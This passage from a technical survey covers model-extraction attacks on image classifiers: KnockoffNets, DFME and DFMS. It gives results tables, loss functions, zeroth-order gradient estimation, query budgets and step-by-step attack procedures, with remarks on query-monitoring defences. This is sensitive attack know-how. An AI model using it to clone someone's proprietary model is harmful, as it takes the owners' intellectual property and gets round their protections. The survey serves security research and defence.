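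A varied pool can also cover some classes poorly. When Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 ImageNet images to their CIFAR-10 victim, it labelled relatively few of them "deer" or "horse". The clone was weak on those classes, with 84% accuracy against the victim's 95% on deer and 79% against 96% on horses. On cars it nearly matched the victim, with 95% against 97%. An attacker can't see the victim's training data but can count how often the victim predicts each class, and a very low count is a sign that the clone will do poorly on that class.

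The same team also built a filter to detect KnockoffNets queries, a classifier that separates images like the victim's from all others. Its results show how much ImageNet resembles each victim's data. If the classifier easily separates the two sets, they look very different.

| Victim | ImageNet pictures recognised as foreign | Victim's own kind recognised | Clone's normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
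| Caltech256 | 63% | 56% | 0.97× |
| CUBS200 | 93% | 93% | 0.91× |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 0.93× |
| GTSRB | 99% | 99% | 0.97× |
| Diabetic5 | 99% | 99% | 0.75× |

The filter barely separated Caltech256 from ImageNet and almost perfectly separated traffic signs from ImageNet, yet the clones of both victims reached 0.97×. Five victims are too few for a firm rule, and the filter may have reacted partly to the blur of the enlarged CIFAR-10 and traffic sign pictures. Still, a pool can evidently work very well even when it looks nothing like the victim's data.

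### KnockoffNets as a baseline in other papers

Researchers who propose a new attack usually compare it with KnockoffNets, and they choose the image pool that KnockoffNets uses. In *MAZE*, a paper on another data-free attack, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) report normalised accuracies from 0.52× to 0.97× for KnockoffNets. Their clones started from random parameters, so pretraining did not affect the results. They also tried random noise as queries.

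| Victim | Surrogate images | KnockoffNets clone | Clone from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (91.0%) | MNIST | 47.3% (0.52×) | 37.6% (0.41×) |
| SVHN (95.3%) | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% (0.97×) | 77.7% (0.82×) |
| GTSRB (97.4%) | CIFAR-10 | 89.9% (0.92×) | 18.6% (0.19×) |
| CIFAR-10 (92.3%) | CIFAR-100 | 82.6% (0.89×) | 10.0% (0.11×) |

Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that KnockoffNets needs a surrogate set that represents the victim's data, and they attribute the 0.52× result to the visual difference between digits and clothing. But traffic signs also look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and the traffic sign clone trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.92×. Noise reached only 0.19× on the same task, so the task isn't trivial. The traffic sign result is some of the best evidence for Orekondy and colleagues' claim, even though it comes from a paper that argues against the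 attack. MNIST, the pool that failed, is the least varied of the three.

Sanyal and colleagues report lower figures for KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10. They attacked an AlexNet with 82.5% accuracy, using a half-capacity version of it as the clone. The image pool held either 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to any in CIFAR-10 or 10 of those classes chosen at random. The clone reached 65.7% accuracy (0.80× the victim's) with 40 classes and 46.6% (0.56×) with 10.

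Both pools were equally unrelated to the victim's task, so the 19-point drop must come from the smaller number and variety of images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so one pool held 20,000 images and the other 5,000. The small pool was still useful to Black-Box Ripper, which trains a generator on such images instead of sending them to the victim unchanged, and reached 77.9% with the 10 classes.

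### Why the results differ

All these groups attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier, which makes it possible to line up their results.

| Surrogate images | Distinct images | Clone's normalised accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.98× | Truong and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 0.93× | Atli and colleagues |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.89× | Kariyappa and colleagues |
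| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 20,000 | 0.80× | Sanyal and colleagues |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 0.70× | Truong and colleagues |
| 10 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 5,000 | 0.56× | Sanyal and colleagues |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 0.39× | Truong and colleagues |

Two teams used the same pool, CIFAR-100, and their results differ by 0.09×. They used different victims, clones and training methods, so a gap of less than 0.09× between papers is weak evidence that one pool is better than another. Larger gaps mostly correspond to differences in the variety and number of images in the pool.

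Overlap in subject matter also helps. CIFAR-100 has no class in common with CIFAR-10, but it includes buses, pickup trucks and wolves, which are close to trucks and dogs. Whether such a pool counts as related depends on the definition. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish images that share the context of the victim's data from images that don't, and found that many pools presented as unrelated partly overlap with the victim's data. They counted a pool as unrelated if more than half of its images were unrelated, and they want researchers to check for overlap and report it. They also note that related images may be the most practical choice for a real attacker, yet few papers test them.

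Image size is another likely cause. Atli and colleagues attacked a five-layer traffic sign classifier that takes 32 by 32 pixel images. Shrinking a 224 by 224 photograph to that size leaves one pixel for every 49, and their ImageNet clone reached only 0.59×. Kariyappa and colleagues attacked another traffic sign classifier with CIFAR-10 pictures, which were made for that size, and got 0.92× with half as many images. The victims had different designs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

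Pretrained weights are the hardest factor to allow for. Orekondy and colleagues started their main clones from ImageNet weights, and Atli and colleagues started all of theirs that way. These weights add a great deal of accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attacker who also queries with ImageNet pictures gets help from the same collection twice. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only 18 of 47 papers state how the clone started. Nine of the 18 report training it from scratch, seven report using pretrained weights and two report trying both. Only seven papers give this information for the victim. For most published results, a reader can't tell how much of the clone's accuracy came from the queries.

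### Starting from a large pretrained model

Attackers can now start from much stronger public models than the ResNets of 2019. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) tested clones built on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Their largest, ViT-L/16, has 303 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. They trained only the last layer and kept the rest of the pretrained network fixed.

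The attackers sent just 5,000 random ImageNet pictures and received only class names in return. They set aside a tenth of the pictures for choosing settings. The table shows results for a ViT-L/16 clone against two kinds of victim. The ResNet-34 victims had all their layers trained for the task, while the ViT-L/16 victims had only their last layer trained.

| Task | ResNet-34 victim | Its clone | ViT-L/16 victim | Its clone |
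|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 94.7% (0.97×) | 97.6% | 94.5% (0.97×) |
| Indoor67 | 78.7% | 41.6% (0.53×) | 87.4% | 59.0% (0.68×) |
| Caltech256 | 81.4% | 56.1% (0.69×) | 94.1% | 62.8% (0.67×) |

The CIFAR-10 result is high for so few pictures. Atli and colleagues, who also received only class names, got at most 84.4% with 20 times as many ImageNet pictures. Raj and Varma explain why copying is easy by showing that the pretrained transformer groups CIFAR-10 pictures by class before it has trained on any of them, so the attacker only has to learn the name of each group.

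The other two tasks have many more classes, so 4,500 training pictures average 67 per indoor scene and 18 per Caltech256 category. The clones may therefore be weaker more because they had few training pictures than because the pictures matched poorly. Orekondy and colleagues' clones did much better on both tasks with an older network, but they were trained with 12 times as many queries and full probabilities.

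Starting the clone from a stronger model helps against some victims but not all. For a ViT-B/16 victim trained on indoor scenes, a ViT-L/16 clone agreed with the victim on 46.8% of test images and a ResNet-34 clone on only 25.4%. Against some of the smaller victims, the ResNet-34 clone matched or beat the transformers, especially on Indoor67 and Caltech256.

In theory, the choice of pictures could matter very little if the victim's owner trained only the last layer of a public model and the attacker has the same model. The attacker then lacks only that layer's parameters, of which there are 10,250 for ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10. If the victim returns full probabilities, the attacker could recover these parameters from any sufficiently varied pictures by solving equations, as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression. Raj and Varma's experiments don't test this, because their victims returned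 only class names.

Their results show that a strong pretrained model can greatly reduce the number of queries on an easy task with a varied pool. They used only ImageNet pictures, so their results don't show whether such a model would also make up for a bad pool. The nearest evidence is Atli and colleagues' retina experiment, in which the clones also started from ImageNet weights but used an older and weaker network, and none got above 41.9%.

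## DFME: generating queries where victim and clone disagree

An attacker who has no suitable images can generate them. In data-free model extraction (DFME), Truong and colleagues train a generator to produce images on which the victim and the clone disagree, and they train the clone to match the victim on those images. The images don't have to look like real objects. The paper shows four from the end of an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and none resembles the animals and vehicles the victim had learned to recognise.

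DFME grew out of distillation. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for compressing networks that anyone can download but whose training images are private. That method uses the network's gradients and logits. An attacker has neither, so Truong and colleagues estimate the gradients from extra queries and reconstruct the logits from the probabilities.

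### Training two networks against each other

DFME involves three networks: the victim V, the clone S (the papers call it the student) and the generator G. The generator takes a list z of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, and returns an image G(z). A loss L measures how far apart the victim's and the clone's answers to that image are. The objective is

min over S, max over G, of E_z [ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

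where E_z is the average over the random inputs. The attacker adjusts G to make the average disagreement as large as possible and S to make it as small as possible. The victim never changes.

DFME's contest between generator and clone resembles the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a well-known method for producing realistic images. A GAN's generator learns to imitate a fixed collection of real photographs. DFME has no such collection, and its generator's target keeps changing, because an image stops being useful once the clone's output matches the victim's.

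Fang and colleagues argue for concentrating on hard images. Two networks do the same job if they agree on every possible image, but nobody can check them all. The disagreement on hard images is larger than the average over all images, so an attacker who reduces the first also limits the second. This works only if the generator finds the hard images, which nothing guarantees. The argument also covers all possible images, nearly all of which look like noise, while the attacker wants a clone that works on photographs. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

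Adversarial training of this kind often fails because the generator starts to produce the same few images. Fang and colleagues expect the problem to correct itself here, because the clone quickly learns to match the victim on the repeated images. The disagreement on them then falls, and the next updates push the generator towards new images.

One round of DFME, with the settings of the main experiments, goes as follows:

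1. The generator turns 256 random inputs into 256 images.
2. The attacker sends the victim each image and a slightly shifted copy of it, 512 queries in all. From the answers, the attacker estimates how each image would have to change for the disagreement to grow.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator's parameters accordingly.
4. The generator produces 256 new images. The attacker sends them to the victim and adjusts the clone to match the answers. This step runs five times and costs 1,280 queries.

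Rounds continue until the query budget runs out. Fang and colleagues also used five clone steps per generator step, which they found kept training stable. They warn that many more would bias the clone, because the generated images may be useless, especially early in training.

The printed algorithm contains a sign that contradicts the objective. It updates both the clone and the generator by subtracting the learning rate times the gradient of the loss, which reduces the loss. That is right for the clone, but it would train the generator to produce images on which the victim and clone agree. Fang and colleagues define the generator's loss as the clone's loss multiplied by −1, so the same subtraction increases the disagreement. Truong and colleagues probably kept the form of the update and left out this definition. They write repeatedly that the generator maximises the disagreement, although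 one sentence swaps the roles of the generator and the clone.

### Why the generator needs the victim's gradient

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how changing each of the generator's parameters would affect the disagreement between victim and clone. Changing a parameter alters the image, which changes both models' outputs. The attacker can compute the generator's and clone's parts of this chain exactly, but the victim's part depends on parameters the attacker doesn't have.

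Training the clone doesn't raise this problem. The victim's output for an image doesn't depend on the clone's parameters, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed target.

To train the generator, Truong and colleagues use zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients by evaluating a function at nearby points. They estimate the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the generated image, then compute exactly how the generator's parameters should change to move the image in that direction. They work with the image because a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has only 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), while a generator has millions of parameters.

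### Forward differences

The estimate comes from the forward-difference formula:

gradient ≈ (1/m) · Σ d · [ f(x + ε·u) − f(x) ] / ε · u

Here f(x) is the disagreement on image x, d is the number of values in the image, u is a random direction of length 1, and ε is the step size, 0.001 in the experiments. The sum runs over m random directions. For each one, the attacker takes a small step, measures how much the disagreement rises or falls, and multiplies the direction by the resulting slope.

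Suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is (2, 1). The slope in the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. With d = 2, the estimate is 2 × 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which is a poor match. The slope in a second direction, (0.8, −0.6), is 1.0, which gives an estimate of (1.6, −1.2). The average of the two estimates is (2.0, 1.0), the true gradient. The average is exact because the two directions are at right angles and the image has only two values.

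The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this factor applies to directions of length 1 and is not needed if the attacker draws them from a normal distribution.

With 3,072 values and a single direction, the estimate is very rough. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) derives its variance as d − 1 times the squared length of the true gradient, where d is the number of values, even when the slope is exact. For these images, that is 3,071 times. The estimate is typically almost perpendicular to the true gradient, at an angle of about 89 degrees. A smaller step doesn't help, according to Liu and colleagues, and one that is too small lets noise in the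 answers hide the difference. Using more directions does help, because the error shrinks in proportion to their number.

The accurate alternative is to shift each of the 3,072 values in turn. That takes 3,073 queries per image and 786,688 for a batch of 256, which would use up a budget of 20 million in 25 generator steps. Truong and colleagues rejected this method because it needed too many queries, and used one random direction per image instead.

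The generator's last layer applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, because a victim may reject values outside its input range. Adding a step to a pixel already close to 1 could push it out of that range. Truong and colleagues therefore add the step just before the tanh, so the shifted image stays within bounds however large the value there. For example, if that value is 3, the pixel is 0.99505, and a step of 0.001 raises it only to 0.99506.

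### How a bad gradient can be good enough

Fang and colleagues had called the teacher's gradient indispensable early in training, when the clone hasn't learned anything and can't guide the generator. DFME uses an estimate of this gradient that is almost entirely noise. But the estimate points along a random direction if disagreement rises that way, and in the opposite direction if it falls. Each update therefore contains a small push towards more disagreement, while the random part probably averages out over thousands of updates with 256 images each.

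Truong and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing the estimated gradient half of the time. This kept the estimates the same size but made them as likely to point downhill as uphill. The clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 then never exceeded 20%, where random guessing gives 10%.

This control shows that the generator needs a direction that is right on average. It doesn't show that the direction must include information from the victim, because the flip reversed the gradient of the whole disagreement, which also depends on the clone.

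### Why the loss matters

KnockoffNets trains the clone with cross-entropy, which amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities. DFME instead compares logits and adds up the absolute differences:

L = Σ | v(k) − s(k) |

where v(k) and s(k) are the victim's and the clone's logits for class k. This is the ℓ1 loss. If the victim's logits are 1, 0 and −1 and the clone's are 1.1, 0 and −1.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2.

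The two losses behave differently as the clone gets close to the victim. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the clone's first logit down towards the victim's. The victim's logits stay at 1, 0 and −1, which correspond to the cat picture's probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

| Clone's logits | Push from the ℓ1 loss | Push from KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 0, −2.00 | 1 | 0.202 |
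| 1.10, 0, −1.10 | 1 | 0.027 |
| 1.01, 0, −1.01 | 1 | 0.003 |

The gradient of the ℓ1 loss with respect to each of the clone's logits depends only on whether that logit is above or below the victim's, so its magnitude stays at 1 however small the gap. The gradient of the KL loss equals the difference between the clone's and victim's probabilities, so it shrinks as they converge.

The fading gradient is harmless in ordinary distillation, since a student that matches its teacher has little left to learn. But DFME also trains the generator with the same loss, so once the clone agrees with the victim on the current images, a KL loss gives the generator hardly any signal about where to find new disagreements. Fang and colleagues had already noticed this and compared four losses on CIFAR-10. Mean absolute error (the ℓ1 loss divided by the number of classes) did best.

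Truong and colleagues derive the effect for the gradient with respect to the image. With the ℓ1 loss it is

Σ sign( v(k) − s(k) ) · ( ∂v(k)/∂x − ∂s(k)/∂x )

so each class contributes the full difference between the two networks' sensitivities to the image. With KL divergence, each class's contribution also carries a factor δ(k), the relative gap between the victim's probability and the clone's, and this factor goes to zero as the clone improves. The softmax function shrinks the result further or at best leaves its length unchanged.

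Data-Free Model Extraction presents this as a hypothesis, because a rigorous proof would need further assumptions. The terms of the ℓ1 sum can cancel each other, and the two networks' sensitivities may become more alike as the clone improves, which would weaken both gradients. Measurements from an attack on CIFAR-10 fit the hypothesis. The KL gradient shrank markedly as the clone's accuracy rose, while the ℓ1 gradient shrank more slowly and by less.

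Sanyal and colleagues later compared the two losses in a soft-label version of their own attack, and the ℓ1 loss raised the clone's accuracy by 3%.

### Recovering logits from probabilities

The ℓ1 loss needs the victim's logits, but the victim returns probabilities, which determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them. Truong and colleagues take the logarithm of each probability and then subtract the mean of the logarithms. For an answer of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

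| Class | Probability | Natural logarithm | Logarithm minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.357 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.88 |
| Mean | | −1.423 | 0 |

The recovered logits equal the victim's true logits if the true logits average zero for each image. The softmax function doesn't require this, and a network could produce logits of 12, 11 and 10, which average 11. But trained classifiers have logits that average very close to zero. Truong and colleagues checked three architectures, and the mean logit was never more than 0.00002 from zero. The recovered logits were off by 0.00002 or less on average, while typical logits are around 1 in size.

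A likely reason is that the cross-entropy loss doesn't push the sum of the logits up or down, because its gradient with respect to the logits always adds up to zero over the classes. Weight decay, a standard penalty that slowly shrinks a network's parameters, then removes whatever sum the random starting values left.

Without the subtraction, the logarithms of the probabilities missed the true logits by 3.9 to 5.0 on average. This offset changes from image to image, which makes it harder to learn than a constant one. It is −1.41 for logits of 1, 0 and −1, and −6.00 for a more confident answer with logits of 6, −3 and −3. A clone trained on the uncorrected logarithms also has to reproduce these shifts, although they don't affect which class wins. The correction gives the clone a simpler target, which would be useful even if the victim's true logits didn't average zero.

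### Where the queries go

Each round costs 512 queries for the generator and 1,280 for the clone, or 1,792 in total. In general, the share of queries that trains the clone is

r = n_S / ( n_S + (m + 1) · n_G )

where n_S and n_G are the numbers of clone and generator steps per round. The term m + 1 counts the original image and its m shifted copies. With five clone steps, one generator step and one direction, r is 5/7, or 71%. Of a budget of 20 million queries, about 14.3 million train the clone and 5.7 million only steer the generator. With ten directions the share falls to 5/16, or 31%, and only 6.25 million queries train the clone.

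A budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 rounds. DFME uses each answer once, whereas KnockoffNets stores its 60,000 answers and trains on them 100 times. Counting repeats, DFME trains its clone on 14.3 million examples, about 2.4 times the 6 million for KnockoffNets, but it needs more than 300 times as many queries.

Truong and colleagues measured how many queries a clone needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of directions. The first and third columns of numbers follow from the formula and the batch size of 256.

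| Directions per image | Share of queries that trains the clone | Queries to reach 85% | Rounds to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.04 million | about 5,600 |
| 3 | 56% | 10.02 million | about 4,300 |
| 5 | 45% | 16.33 million | about 5,800 |
| 8 | 36% | 13.80 million | about 3,900 |
| 10 | 31% | 20.00 million | about 4,900 |

The number of rounds the attacker needs shows no clear trend as directions are added, although better gradient estimates should reduce it. Extra directions mostly increase the number of queries in each round. Truong and colleagues conclude that rough estimates are more efficient, and the comparison between one and ten directions supports this.

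The smaller differences in the table mean little. Eight directions needed fewer queries than five, which suggests that chance plays a large part. The training schedule may also matter. Truong and colleagues last cut the clone's learning rate halfway through training, at 10 million queries in a run of 20 million. The two best results come just after that point, and accuracy often jumps when the learning rate drops.

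Data-Free Model Extraction also suggests reducing the number of queries by first training a mediocre clone on images from another dataset and then improving it with the generator. The paper does not test this.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Truong and colleagues attacked two ResNet-34 victims adapted to small images. The clones were ResNet-18s, which have about half as many layers. The table shows the full attack and two versions, each with one component changed.

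| | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| DFME | 88.1% (0.92×) | 95.2% (0.99×) |
| With KL divergence instead of the ℓ1 loss | 76.7% (0.80×) | 84.7% (0.88×) |
| With uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% (0.77×) | 94.4% (0.98×) |

With 30 million queries, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 89.9% (0.94×). The last 10 million queries therefore bought 1.8 percentage points.

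On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 loss without the logit correction did worse than KL divergence, which works on probabilities and needs no correction. With the correction, the ℓ1 loss raised the clone's accuracy more than 11 points above the KL divergence result. MAZE, the data-free attack that Kariyappa and colleagues developed at the same time, uses KL divergence. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce its published accuracy.

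SVHN is a weaker test of the generator, because random noise alone produced a clone with 84.1% accuracy. DFME adds 11 points to that, but the version with KL divergence adds almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, a clone trained on noise stayed at 10%, so nearly all of DFME's 88.1% is due to the generator.

DFME may lose accuracy because it lacks true gradients. Fang and colleagues, who had them, distilled a ResNet-34 with the same 95.5% accuracy as DFME's victim into a ResNet-18 without any images and reached 93.3%, 5.2 points more than DFME. Part of the gap comes from their longer training, about 25,000 iterations against DFME's 11,000. They also recorded the best accuracy during each run, while Truong and colleagues compare accuracies at the end of the budget.

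The clone that Truong and colleagues trained on 50,000 CIFAR-100 pictures scored 5.4 points higher than DFME's, which took 400 times as many queries. DFME's clone scored far higher, though, than those trained on house numbers or handwritten digits. DFME is therefore most useful to an attacker who can't get varied pictures of any kind, or whose victim's task is unlike anything in public collections. Neither of the two victims tested had such a task.

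### Settings, stopping and a weaker rerun

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets leave out the runs they used to tune the attack. Those runs could add many queries, since comparing one to ten directions alone took five runs, the longest of which used 20 million. An attacker could copy the published settings instead, but they might not work on a different victim.

Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, reran DFME as a baseline for their own attack and got much lower accuracies, even with larger budgets.

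| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Queries | DFME clone in the rerun | DFME clone in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1% | 3 million | 55.8% (0.59×) | – |
| SVHN | 96.5% | 4 million | 86.3% (0.89×) | 95.2% with 2 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 30 million | 59.1% (0.62×) | 89.9% with 30 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 30 million | 24.3% (0.31×) | – |

The CIFAR-10 rerun used the same two architectures as the original, so the architectures don't explain the 30-point drop. One difference is input scale. DFME's generator produces values from −1 to 1, and earlier experiments with attacks of this kind trained the victim on images in the same range. Nguyen and colleagues left the victim's images on a different scale, arguing that an attacker rarely knows the exact range. They also describe a much higher learning rate for the generator, 0.1 against 0.0005 in the original. The rerun doesn't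 test the two changes separately, and researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to tune an old one carefully. Still, the result supports Truong and colleagues' warning that DFME may be sensitive to its settings.

Of these results, only the one for CIFAR-100 comes from a victim with more than ten classes. If it is typical, DFME works poorly when the victim has many classes, but the same doubts about the settings apply.

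Nguyen and colleagues also point out that an attacker without images has trouble knowing when to stop. Each update of the generator changes the kind of image on which the clone trains, so accuracy on real pictures can go down as well as up. Researchers can track that accuracy on the victim's test set, which the attacker doesn't have. The attacker can measure agreement with the victim on generated images, but this is a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. In the MNIST rerun, the clone's average accuracy fell from 58.9% in the third quarter of the query budget to 56.5% in the last, so an attacker who kept going would have ended up with a slightly worse clone.

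### What DFME assumes

Truong (2021) lists the attack's assumptions in a master's thesis, *Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service*. As with KnockoffNets, the attacker knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training data. The victim returns a probability for every class, and its owner has no detection in place, so every query gets a valid answer.

The last assumption is optimistic for an attack that makes 20 million queries with unrecognizable images. *Model-Guardian* (2025), a defence against data-free attacks, reviews a user's record after 50,000 queries and ends the service if it has classed more than half of them as malicious. DFME would have finished 28 of its 11,000 rounds by then. Truong and colleagues say on their project page that DFME is a bigger threat to models that run on the user's own device, where queries are usually unlimited.

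DFME works poorly with a small query budget. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it 5,000 queries against three CIFAR-10 victims, and the clones reached 10.5% to 11.0% accuracy, about the same as guessing. That budget is enough for fewer than three rounds of DFME. The victims also returned only class names, which DFME isn't designed to use, but no attack that trains a generator from scratch could get far in three rounds.

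Image size also limits DFME. Both original victims take images of 3,072 values, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. For the photograph, the variance of a gradient estimate from one direction would be 49 times as large relative to the gradient. Truong and colleagues report no test on images of that size.

DFME also relies on precise probabilities more than KnockoffNets does. Rounding the victim's probabilities to two decimals barely affected KnockoffNets. In DFME, shifting an image by a step of 0.001 usually changes the probabilities by much less than 0.01, so the rounded probabilities for the original and shifted images would mostly be identical and would occasionally differ by far too much. Rounding a probability to zero also breaks the recovery of the logits, because zero has no logarithm.

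Gradient estimation works even less well when the victim returns only class names, because such a small step almost never changes the most likely class. The victim then gives the same answer to both queries, so the estimated gradient reflects only the clone. Later attacks, including DFMS, therefore changed what the generator maximises so that they no longer need the victim's gradient, as *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes.

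## DFMS: stealing from class names alone

Data-free model stealing (DFMS), the attack by Sanyal and colleagues, needs the victim to return only the name of the most likely class for each image. Like DFME, it trains a generator, but this one makes images that resemble a set of proxy images and cover all the victim's classes, rather than images on which the victim and the copy disagree. The proxy images can be computer-generated shapes or photographs of other things.

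The main version, DFMS-HL, uses hard labels, and a variant, DFMS-SL, uses probabilities. Some defences distort the probabilities but keep the most likely class the same. They have no effect on DFMS-HL because it doesn't use the probabilities.

### Why a small step shows nothing

DFME estimates gradients from how the victim's output changes when an image is shifted by 0.001. A class name almost never changes over such a small step, so the victim's gradient appears to be zero.

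The victim's label changes only if the image lies almost exactly on the border between two classes. If the attacker measures disagreement as the ℓ1 distance between that label and the clone's probabilities, a change of label can make the disagreement jump by as much as 2, which gives a slope of 2,000. The estimated slope is therefore zero for nearly every image and far too large for the rest.

In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024), Pei, Lyu and colleagues ran DFME against victims that returned only class names. After 250,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 clone was 12.35% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. That budget covers only about 140 rounds of DFME, which probably explains part of the failure.

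### An earlier method that searches for the border

A small step does change the class name at the border between two classes. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) uses this to estimate probabilities from class names. Its method, ZSDB3KD, was meant for compressing networks, but it assumes the same access as a hard-label attack.

Suppose the victim calls a picture "cat". ZSDB3KD moves from it towards a picture that the victim calls "dog" and finds the point where the answer flips by repeatedly halving the interval. It then shifts that point along the border until it is as close to the cat picture as possible. The remaining distance r shows how far the cat picture is from being a dog. After doing this for every other class, the method computes

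score of class k = (1 / r(k)) / R²

score of the picture's own class = R / R²

where R is the sum of 1/r(k) over the other classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the border with "dog" is at a distance of 2 and the border with "truck" at 5, R is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The scores for cat, dog and truck are 1.43, 1.02 and 0.41, and the probabilities are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

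Wang also had to produce the images. A network's training images usually lie further from its borders than noise does, so the method starts from noise and moves each image away from the nearest border, for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10. A small AlexNet trained on these images and their shifted, flipped and rotated copies reached 59.46% accuracy, against 79.30% for the network it copied. Without the added copies it reached 37.58%, and training on plain noise gave 13.53%.

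Wang used 8,000 images for each of the ten classes and up to 5,000 queries per search, so the final labelling alone could take 400 million queries. Sanyal and colleagues put the total at 4 billion, or 50,000 per image. Wang made little attempt to reduce the number of queries, though. In a related experiment with real training images, searches of about 100 queries already gave satisfactory results, so the method could probably work with far fewer.

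### The clone as a stand-in

Sanyal and colleagues use the clone's gradients in place of the victim's, without trying to recover the hidden probabilities. Computing the clone's gradients takes no queries. As the clone trains on the victim's labels, its responses to an image should become more like the victim's.

The clone can't replace the victim in DFME's objective, because the disagreement between the clone and itself is always zero. DFMS instead trains the generator to make images that resemble the proxy images and are spread evenly over the classes. It uses the clone only for the second goal, to estimate which class each image belongs to.

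The clone's gradients thus replace less of the victim's information than the idea suggests. The generator can use them to make more images of a neglected class, but not to find the images the clone gets wrong. Sanyal and colleagues don't measure how closely the two networks' gradients agree. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later attack, describes the training of the DFMS generator as "entirely independent of the victim", but it depends on the victim indirectly, through the labels on which the clone trains.

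Much of DFMS's design comes from DeGAN, an earlier distillation method that two of the three DFMS authors helped develop. DeGAN also trains a generator on unrelated images and balances the classes, but it needs the original network's gradients, whereas DFMS uses the clone's.

### The attack step by step

1. The attacker trains a generator and a discriminator on the proxy images. The discriminator is a network that learns to tell proxy images from generated ones. This step needs no queries.
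2. The attacker sends the victim 50,000 images, some of them proxy images and some generated, and trains a first clone on the class names.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the generator so that its images still pass as proxy images but also cover all the classes, as judged by the first clone. This step needs no queries either.
4. The attacker sends the victim 50,000 images from the improved generator and trains a new clone on them from scratch.
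5. The attacker then alternates between the networks. Each iteration updates the generator and discriminator once, with the clone fixed, and then updates the clone once on a new batch of images that the victim has labelled. This continues until the query budget runs out.

The first clone can be poor because it only has to classify images well enough to improve the generator, which then provides better training images for the next clone. With drawn shapes as proxy images, the first clone reached only 44.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

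DFMS uses every query to get a label for training the clone, whereas DFME uses 29% of its queries to train the generator. Sanyal and colleagues also tried updating the generator or the clone less often, which mostly lowered accuracy, although updating the generator every second iteration was marginally better. A full attack on one graphics card took about 5 hours for CIFAR-10 and 10 hours for CIFAR-100.

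### The three losses

The clone trains with cross-entropy on the victim's class name, as KnockoffNets does with hard labels:

clone loss = − log q(c)

where c is the class that the victim named and q(c) is the probability the clone gives it.

The adversarial loss comes from ordinary GAN training. The discriminator D gives each image a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a proxy image. The two networks compete over

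average of log D(proxy image) + average of log( 1 − D(generated image) )

The discriminator is trained to maximize this sum and the generator to minimize it. Suppose D gives proxy images 0.8 and generated images 0.3. The sum is log 0.8 + log 0.7 = −0.58. If the generator improves until D gives its images 0.6, the sum falls to log 0.8 + log 0.4 = −1.14. This loss gives the generator an image prior, which is a preference for images with the general look of the proxy set.

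The printed algorithm updates the discriminator by subtracting the gradient of this sum, which would make the discriminator worse at its task. The equations in the text update it in the right direction, so this is probably a misprint.

The class-diversity loss keeps the classes balanced. The attacker runs a batch of generated images through the clone and averages the probabilities for each class. With α(k) for the average of class k, the loss is

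class-diversity loss = Σ α(k) · log α(k)

Here is a batch of three images, all of which the clone takes for cats:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Image 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Image 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average α | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| α · log α | −0.179 | −0.230 | −0.230 |

The loss is −0.639. A batch with one clear cat, one clear dog and one clear truck would average one third for each class and reach the minimum of −1.099. The loss depends only on the average, so three ambiguous images, each given a probability of one third for every class by the clone, would also reach the minimum.

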